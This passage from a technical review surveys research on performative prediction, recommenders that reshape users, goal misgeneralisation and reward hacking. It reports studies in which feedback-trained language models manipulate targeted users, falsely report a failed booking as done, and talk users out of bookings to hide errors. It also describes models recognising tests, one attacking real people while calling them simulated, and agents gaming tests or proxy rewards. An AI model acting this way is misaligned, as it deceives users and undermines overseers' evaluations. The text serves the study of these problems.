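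A simplified form of Perdomo and colleagues' example is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the model's prediction. Suppose the chance is 70% if the model predicts 50%, and each additional percentage point in the prediction raises it by 0.2 points. If the model predicts 70%, the true chance becomes 74%. Retraining on the new data raises the prediction to 74%, which makes the true chance 74.8%. With further retraining, both settle at 75%. At this stable point, the model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

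But a model that predicts 83.3% does better than the stable model. It raises the true chance to 76.7%, and its average squared error per toss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. Its prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the error. In general, if the model predicts ½ + θ and the true chance is ½ + μ + εθ, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the best point is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Here μ and ε are both 0.2.

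Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the loss of a new model θ that replaces an old model φ:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Their split is the same as the choices-first split, but they call the first term learning and the second steering. In the coin example, moving from the stable point to the best one raises the loss on the old data by 0.0069, while steering lowers the loss by 0.0111, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

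Ordinary retraining doesn't search for such gains. If the data react weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved, it converges to the stable point, where new data give the developer no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. Finding the best point requires trying other models and seeing how the data respond.

The data can also be misleading about people outside the sample. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses cases in which both existing and potential users of an app react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The paper's bounds show a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

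### Are gains from changed inputs legitimate?

Krueger and colleagues regard changing the audience as a form of cheating in many cases, including news recommendation. The argument can be set out like this:

1. The score is supposed to measure how well the system does a task.
2. The task is to deal with the inputs as they come.
3. The system raised its score by changing the inputs.
4. It would do no better on the original inputs.
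5. So the higher score doesn't show that it does the task better.

The recommender that loses its unpredictable users fits every step, assuming the publisher wanted it to serve the readers it had.

A system can change its inputs in a desirable way. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which predicts a crash and prompts the driver to brake, so the crash doesn't happen. People want the alarm to prevent crashes, but a simple accuracy score would count each one it prevents as a mistaken prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar case in US schools that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help.

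Suppose a coding agent learns to run the tests before it edits a program. It then has the error messages when it makes its next edit, so it succeeds more often. It may be no better than before at fixing code without them, which makes the fourth premise true. But the second premise fails again, because the developers supplied the tests for the agent to use. If the agent instead rewrites the tests so that they always pass, the argument works, because the developers meant the tests to stay as they were.

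The deciding factor in all these cases is whether the designers meant that part of the situation to be open to change. Krueger and colleagues reach the same criterion. In their view, a score specifies only the goal, and a system that raises it by means the designers didn't intend can still be behaving badly.

The criterion is limited to judging whether a gain counts as success at the job the designers had in mind. Designers may not have thought about some part of the situation until a system changes it, and they may intend something that is bad for users. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm with enough influence can steer people towards behaviour that suits its predictions. Such a firm may be doing this intentionally.

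A system can also improve its score illegitimately by changing its choices while its inputs stay the same. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The audience was always the same 20 personas, so the models could gain only by writing differently. After one kind of training, Qwen3-8B's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama 3.1 8B also won more often after the same training, but its share of posts with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

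### Incentives a learner may not follow

A system that could raise its score by changing its inputs won't necessarily learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

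The recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some users are easier to predict than others. This incentive may stay hidden from a system that learns only from the current click, because it gets no data on how its recommendations change the audience. Even when the incentive is revealed, the system may not pursue it if it can't identify which articles drive people away, or if it has easier ways to raise its score.

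This makes a good result hard to interpret. A recommender that doesn't change its audience may have no way of learning to do so, or it may need more training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two very simple tests in which a learner should quickly pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the first example, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If each number otherwise has a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second reduces it to about 1.25.

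The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. These are its rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Because the discount rate is zero, the agent is supposed to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means the agent is giving up current reward to improve its own later situations.

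### An outer loop reveals the incentive

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. This outer loop often made the learners fail both tests, especially with large populations and short intervals. The score and the basic learning method had not changed.

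One reason is that the outer loop works over a longer time horizon. A learner that cooperated earlier in an interval can have a better score at the end of it, and the program then copies that learner. When Krueger and colleagues instead used an outer loop based on REINFORCE, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

With population-based training, however, agents cooperated even when the interval was a single step. This is likely because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in better states. Selection therefore favours them, even though cooperating lowers their current reward.

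The same correlation can mislead an agent that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. The agent again ignored future reward. It acted at random a tenth of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20 it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

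An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Whenever its estimate for defecting rises above its estimate for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and the estimate for defecting falls again. Some agents were still cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps. This failure to learn to defect occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and started it in the state that follows cooperation.

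They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to whichever agent comes next. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, and every Q-learning run ended in defection. The main exception was small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

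### The recommender simulation

The third experiment was closer to a real application. At each step, a user of one of ten types arrives, and a small neural network chooses one of ten types of article to put at the top. Users become more loyal to the service in proportion to their interest in that article. Their interest in its topic also grows, whatever the topic is. The audience therefore changes under any recommender, and the experiment tests whether an outer loop that selects for accuracy makes the audience change more.

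With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and further. The mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and more. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

Better recommendations might cause more change by themselves, since an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared systems at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the audience changed more under the outer loop than under ordinary training, while at low accuracy it changed less. This suggests that selection favours systems that change their users, but only once the systems predict those users fairly well.

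Context swapping didn't work here. It slowed learning when there was no outer loop and hardly affected the shift when there was one. The copies of the environment start with the same users but diverge over time, so a recommender that suits the users in one copy may not suit those in the next. In the unit tests, by contrast, all the copies followed the same simple rule throughout.

### When the inputs are people

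In *Hidden Incentives*, the recommender learned only from immediate clicks. Some companies train recommenders by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period, which gives the system a direct reason to change its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with users who are easier to satisfy when they have certain tastes. They compared a short-sighted recommender, one trained for long-term engagement, and one trained with penalties for changing users' tastes:

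| Value of the items users chose | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the tastes users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but the items its users chose had almost no value by their original tastes. The penalties greatly reduced this problem but also lowered engagement. Training with penalties gave all three rows equal weight, so good results in the last two are partly what the system was trained to produce.

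The short-sighted system moved users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Ignoring the future therefore removes a reason to influence users but doesn't stop the influence. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing tastes would raise the system's score, so we can't infer from the experiment how common the problem is in real systems.

Users of language models may change in similar ways. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated requests don't necessarily reflect a fixed preference. If developers then train the model on these requests or on users' ratings, it learns from preferences it helped to form. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes this loop.

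*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave the later conversation better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised its score by making users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

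Conversations with a simulated therapist lasted only one turn, so the model couldn't affect later messages. It still learned to encourage harmful wishes in users who would reward it for this. When only 2% of users would do so, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest. The model changed its choices in particular states, and user ratings failed as a proxy reward. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference from the original model.

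The remedies only partly worked. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour remained common even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. In another setting, a booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination, which meant it did not have to report the error if they gave up.

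All these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where the incentive to influence users should be stronger. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps.

A model can also change its inputs without further training. In one experiment in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026), GPT-4 revised its Twitter posts over several rounds of feedback. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt told it to avoid toxic posts. Only the text it started from changed between rounds, so the whole gain in engagement was a situation effect.

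The loop doesn't need an incentive. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if Democrats and Republicans prefer different language models and each model learns from its own users. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two models in a pair gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. In every run, the differences followed party lines on average.

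Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models. Small initial differences between the models attracted different audiences, whose feedback could make the models differ more. When the researchers let users choose freely but shuffled the feedback between models, most of the separation disappeared. Shuffling, like context swapping, breaks the link between a system and the audience it has attracted. In a separate training experiment with a small model, drawing all feedback from the general population cut the share of answers that differed from 31.9% to 3.8%.

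In an earlier experiment, people's political identity predicted which existing model they chose, which supports the first part of this loop. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice and react to the differences that this kind of training produces.

### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose changing what the system gets credit for. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Users' political beliefs might be an example. The system should respond to these beliefs without gaining from changes it makes to them.

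Training with a path-specific objective goes like this:

1. The designers draw a diagram of what influences what, and mark the delicate parts.
2. For each decision, they estimate how the delicate parts would develop if the system took some default action instead.
3. They calculate the reward that the system's chosen action would bring if the delicate parts developed in that default way.
4. They train the system to maximise this reward.

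The calculation is similar to the one that separated the effects of a treatment in the sepsis simulator. It counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate parts. The diagram then has no route from the action through those parts to the reward, so the system has nothing to gain by controlling them. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a route from its decision to its goal.

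In Farquhar and colleagues' first example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and values the short path as if the person were still there. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

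They also tested the method on the recommender from *Hidden Incentives*, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Interests changed less than under ordinary training, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change later.

Users' interests still changed, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. The method removes the system's incentive to influence users, but some influence remains, so the method is safe only if that influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove.

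The method also requires the designers to have a correct causal diagram and to be able to observe the delicate parts at least partly, which is hard when those parts are beliefs. They must also estimate what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine these effects, although a simulator can calculate them.

The method also reduces reward. The agent in the ice cream example gives up 9 of the 10 points it could have had. Its designers want that result only if they were right to protect the person's position, which they have to judge for themselves. In the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the system influence their loyalty, reasoning that good service should win loyal users. The system can therefore still gain by driving away the users it predicts badly.

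## What behaviour in visited states reveals about learned goals

A path-specific objective determines what a system gets credit for, but its designers still have to find out which goal the trained system pursues, usually from only its behaviour and score. A goal here means a reward function that the agent acts as if it were maximising. Two agents that have behaved identically so far can therefore have different goals if they would act differently in other situations.

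There is a simple argument that good behaviour reveals less about an agent's goal than it seems to:

1. Training corrects an agent's behaviour only in the states it visits.
2. Overseers mostly observe the agent in those same states.
3. Several goals lead to the same behaviour there.
4. As the agent improves, it often visits a narrower set of states.
5. So its score can rise while the evidence about its goal gets weaker.

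Suppose a robot is meant to collect a coin on its way to an exit. The coin lies on the shortest route, so a robot that is only heading for the exit picks it up anyway. An untrained robot strays from the route in 20% of its runs, and then it has to go back for the coin or head straight for the exit. A trained robot strays in only 1% of its runs and collects more coins. In a hundred recorded runs, about 20 could reveal the untrained robot's goal, but on average only one could reveal the trained robot's, and there is a 37% chance that none could. The recordings from before training still exist, but they show a policy that the robot no longer follows.

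All four premises have exceptions, and some of the exceptions are large.

### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose the robot's reward function gives w for the coin and 1 − w for the exit. The shortest route reaches both, so the total is 1 for every w between 0 and 1, and all these goals produce the same behaviour and the same score. If the robot strays to a place where it can reach either the coin or the exit but not both, and it chooses the exit, then w is at most one half, assuming the robot acts optimally. Infinitely many values of w are still possible. The problem of whether behaviour is enough to determine a reward function is called reward identifiability.

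The problem gets worse as the agent visits fewer states. Suppose a policy is optimal for a reward function R, and a second function equals R for every state and action that comes up under this policy but is lower, by any amount, everywhere else. Under the second function, the policy earns the same return as before and no other policy earns more than it did under R, so the policy is still optimal. Therefore, if there are no vases on a robot's usual path, its behaviour there can't show whether it is indifferent to broken vases or would go far out of its way to avoid breaking them.

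We can infer something about an agent's goals from the states it avoids. If the robot passes an open door, and going in would mean giving up the coin, then it presumably values the room no more than the coin. But it could value the room almost as much, or see it as a disaster. The inference also requires the robot to know what is in the room, since an agent may avoid a good option because it gave up on it after a few unlucky tries.

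Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply the same idea to whole environments, which they call levels. They compare the true goal R, which training rewards correctly, with an unintended goal R̃, which they call a proxy goal. (A proxy reward is different, because there the training signal itself departs from what the designers want.) A level can't tell the two goals apart if

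{best policies for R̃} ⊆ {best policies for R}

On such a level, the best way to pursue the unintended goal is also the best way to pursue the true one, so training there never discourages pursuing the unintended goal.

A few training levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops within ε of the best possible average return, training can produce a policy with the wrong goal whenever the share of such levels is at most ε. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that is in the top left corner of a maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets an average training return within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later levels, and missing it lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time, the mouse's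 average return falls more than 0.45 short of the best possible. The theorem shows that training can produce such a mouse, but not how likely this is.

### Habits that work only on the usual path

An agent can also make different goals look alike by keeping to its usual paths. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, use the term policy confounding for a false correlation between observations and rewards that exists only because of this habit.

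Their main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. It doesn't see the signal again, but it can remember past observations. The right goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong one −1, and each step −0.1.

Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location encodes the signal. It can then forget the colour, follow whichever path it is on, and still reach the right goal every time.

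For the formal definition, let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent still uses, such as its location. Policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent arrives by its usual route. On the right, "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) directly, so the agent may be in any state that shares those features. In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always gets +1. If a researcher puts it there, it gets +1 or −1, depending on a signal that its location no longer reveals.

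To test this, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and put ice in the middle of a test version. The ice pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can cross back in a few extra steps, while one that relies on its location heads for the wrong goal. The agent could also take these routes in the ordinary maze, so it may well have done so while it was still exploring.

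The agents trained with PPO, which learns only from fresh data, did better in the icy maze at first. Then they committed to their two paths, and their return on the ice fell. An overseer who watched only the ordinary maze would have missed the decline.

The agents initially learned to use the signal in places where they later ignored it. Suau and colleagues gave the network the same recent observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and compared the resulting action probabilities. After 10,000 steps, the colour had a strong influence near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the start.

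Keeping older data prevented this decline. Agents trained with DQN, a method that reuses stored experience, still performed optimally on the ice long after they had settled on a policy, as long as the store held 100,000 experiences. When it held only the latest 10,000, their performance on the ice declined too. Continued exploration helped the agents with the small store, and replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline. These results are averages over ten runs.

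Random actions don't always help. In another of their environments, Key2Door, an agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. After training, it can act as if it has the key whenever it is near the door, so it makes the wrong move if it starts an episode there without the key. Adding randomness didn't fix this.

An agent that makes a wrong choice off its usual path may lack information, even if it seems to have a different goal. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and makes copies in a printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. An observer might conclude that it was trying to make copies, when it had only lost track of what it had been asked for.

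### Giving rare cases more weight

Suau later studied whether the advantage function can weaken such habits. In that paper's version of Key2Door, the agent gets +1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key. A counter in the agent's observation shows whether it has the key, but a network may learn to ignore the counter.

Suppose the network uses only the agent's location. Its estimate of a state's value is then an average over visits with and without the key, weighted by how often each occurs. The advantage is the true value of the action minus this average. In the last cell before the door, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. The advantages depend on how often the agent takes the best action:

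| Chance of taking the best action | Visits to the last cell with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses the raw values, moving right without the key has a value of 0 and contributes nothing to the update. Almost every example that does contribute rewards moving right in that cell, so training does little to make the network's choice depend on the key. With advantages, the common successes count for less and the rare failures strongly discourage moving right without the key.

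This effect arises because training estimates the policy gradient from samples. Subtracting the average would make no difference if training could calculate the gradient exactly. The rare visits without the key also have to appear in the data for their weight of −0.994 to help, and a good policy produces hardly any.

In Suau's experiments, agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions of Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and a third environment, while agents trained on raw values did poorly in the altered versions. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied paths, so their success may come partly from more varied data as well as from the weight given to each example.

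The first paper's PPO agents had failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which cancels the difference in weight between common and rare cases. In Key2Door, agents trained with this rescaling did fail the altered test. GRPO also rescales advantages, within each group of answers, but the experiments didn't include language models. They covered three simple environments that Suau and colleagues had designed to expose the problem. Suau also says that advantages don't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes of reward.

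### When the designers supply the correlation

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's own habits make its location a reliable sign of the right goal. Designers can also build a misleading correlation into the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example, using a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

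Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability problem instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward in CoinRun was correct, because the agent got it if and only if it collected the coin. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur even when the designers specify the goal perfectly.

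Letting an agent act at random in the training environment helps to tell the two problems apart. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent would sometimes take the lower path after a green signal, which would weaken the correlation between location and signal. In CoinRun, the coin would still be at the end of every level. Exploration can therefore weaken a correlation that the policy creates, but the designers have to change the levels to remove one they built in. Key2Door is in between. Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the last cell, partly because it always starts near the key.

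A score alone may not show which goal an agent learned, even when the test levels separate the two goals. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident, so seeing it pass a coin it could easily have reached is better evidence of its goal than the percentage is.

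Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels was enough to prevent the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later varied the share of informative levels in three grid worlds to measure how many training needs. In one, the mouse's cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the unintended goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

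With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key tasks pursued the wrong goal until the goals required different behaviour in about 10% of the training levels. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1%, and training for much longer helped slightly. So there is no general safe percentage, and an agent can see thousands of levels where the goals require different behaviour without learning the intended one.

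### Training also changes behaviour elsewhere

Training can also correct behaviour in states the agent hasn't visited, because a neural network uses the same weights in every state. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level also went for coins elsewhere in the level.

But generalisation also spreads the wrong goal. The original CoinRun agent generalised well enough to run to the end of levels it had never seen. Training changes behaviour in unvisited states without testing that behaviour there.

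In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how orderly this generalisation is. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. If a red cross is the only object in training, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach the cross, the red thing or the red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object.

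Afterwards, each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest, which wouldn't happen if the agents' choices were erratic.

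The agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. Agents trained on one object and then another still preferred features of the first, even if the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the training order could considerably change what the agent preferred afterwards. A good score on the latest task therefore doesn't show that an agent has given up earlier goals.

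This weakens the argument from visited states in one respect. If generalisation follows regular patterns, an overseer who knows an agent's training history can predict its goals in new situations better than they could from its recent behaviour alone. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted their agents' preferences well from training history. But their mazes had only a few objects, and each agent had trained in at most two stages. Nobody can yet make such predictions as precisely for a large language model.

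### Improvement can also provide more evidence

An agent can visit more kinds of state as it improves. A better game player reaches later levels, and a language model that can use a terminal gets error messages it never produced before. These new states help an overseer identify the agent's goal only if the goals it might have learned lead to different behaviour there. A hundred new CoinRun levels with the coin at the end wouldn't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because both goals lead to the same behaviour.

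Skill also makes behaviour easier to interpret. A mouse that keeps bumping into walls could be looking for cheese or for the corner. Suppose the robot from the earlier example heads for its real goal only 55% of the time when it strays. In 20 such runs, it will typically choose its goal 11 times and the alternative 9 times, which favours the correct explanation by only about 1.5 to 1. If the trained robot heads for its goal 95% of the time, a single run usually favours the correct explanation by 19 to 1. The trained robot therefore provides better evidence, unless it never strays.

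The result depends on how unskilled the first robot was. If it chose its real goal 70% of the time, 20 runs would typically give odds of almost 900 to 1, and the evidence would be weaker after training. So a rising score comes with weaker evidence about the goal only when informative situations become rare faster than the agent's behaviour in them becomes clearer.

This calculation assumes the model strays by accident. A model could in principle also steer its own training through what it samples, but according to *Exploration Hacking*, current models don't pursue this on their own.

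### Placing agents in states they avoid

Overseers can put an agent in an informative situation instead of waiting for one to come up, as researchers did with the moved coin, the icy floor and the game-playing agents they started in unusual positions. This is a direct objection to the premise that overseers observe only the states an agent visits in training.

Random starting points are an easy way to do this, but they may vary the wrong thing. If the cheese is always in the corner, starting the mouse in a thousand different places won't show whether it has learned to seek the cheese or the corner, because the best route is the same for both goals. Moving the cheese once could show the difference. The overseer therefore has to suspect the unintended goal or have a way to search for levels that would expose it.

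Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such a search as part of training. For each level, a program calculates the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return. The program trains the agent more often on levels where its regret is high. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so levels with the cheese elsewhere come up more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training keeps regret below ε on the worst possible mix of levels, the agent's return will be within ε of the best on any other mix.

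When only 1% of the levels in the corner task could be used to distinguish the goals, ordinary training failed, but all the regret-based methods trained the mouse to go to the cheese. A program that only selects from existing levels can't find an informative level if there are none. A version that edits levels could still prevent the failure if its edits could move the cheese.

The search also depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In the task with keys and chests, one method used the agent's best past result on a level as this estimate. The agent seldom did well on the informative levels by chance, so its estimated regret there was low, and the method did worse than ordinary training. More basically, the search assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, which designers may have thought about less carefully.

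Once an agent has trained on the staged situations, they are part of its visited states. Training should then produce good behaviour there under several goals, so that behaviour doesn't distinguish between them. Evaluators therefore need some informative situations that they never use for training.

Behaviour in an unfamiliar state can also be hard to interpret. If an agent stands still when it starts in a strange position, as some game-playing agents did, it may not know how to act there. If an agent avoids every obstacle but runs past the coin, that is much clearer evidence that it learned the wrong goal.

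Another difficulty with language models is that a model may recognise the staged situation as a test, which makes it a different state from the real situation it imitates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

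Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to behave well everywhere or only when it suspects a test. If a model of the second kind recognised 96% of tests and misbehaved in the rest, it would pass ten independent tests 66% of the time. Ten passes would therefore raise the evaluator's confidence that the model behaves well everywhere only from 50% to 60%. A hundred passes would raise it to 98% if the model's chance of recognising each test were independent of the others, but repeating the tests would add little if they shared a feature that gave them away.

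This example is too pessimistic as a description of Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out whether awareness of a test affects what the model does. Investigators used tools that examine the model's internal workings, and a judge scored the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect to decide how far to discount a good result.

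Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, during a security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In simulated repetitions, the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

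## Keeping a proxy reward reliable as visited states change

In CoinRun and the mazes, agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Designers often have only a proxy reward, which can itself be wrong. They can check it in the states an existing policy visits, but training then produces a policy that visits other states.

Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. When they trained the policy to raise average speed, it blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Suppose 100 cars are all driving at 50 miles per hour. If ten are then stopped on the ramp and the other 90 speed up to 60, the average rises to 54 even though ten cars never arrive.

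Reward models, networks trained to predict people's judgements, have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model's accuracy on the answers in its training data doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a policy that has learned to write different answers.

### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Let R be the true reward, P the proxy, and J_π(R) the average reward per step under policy π, with later steps discounted as usual. P is a correlated proxy if

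r = E₀[(P − J₀(P)) × (R − J₀(R))] / (σ_P σ_R) > 0

The subscript 0 marks the base policy, E₀ is an average over the states and actions that policy visits, and σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards over those same states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained to maximise P earns less true reward than the base policy, that is, when J_π(R) < J₀(R).

This definition lets P and R differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits, because those states don't affect r. An accurate reward model satisfies it easily. If the model's average squared error under the base policy is at most a tenth of the variance of R, then r is at least 0.9. The definition also depends heavily on the base policy. If that policy is poor, another policy can exploit the proxy considerably without counting as reward hacking.

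### Small changes in choices, large changes in visits

Developers of language models usually guard against reward hacking by penalising changes in the model's choices, measured by KL divergence from the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure instead.

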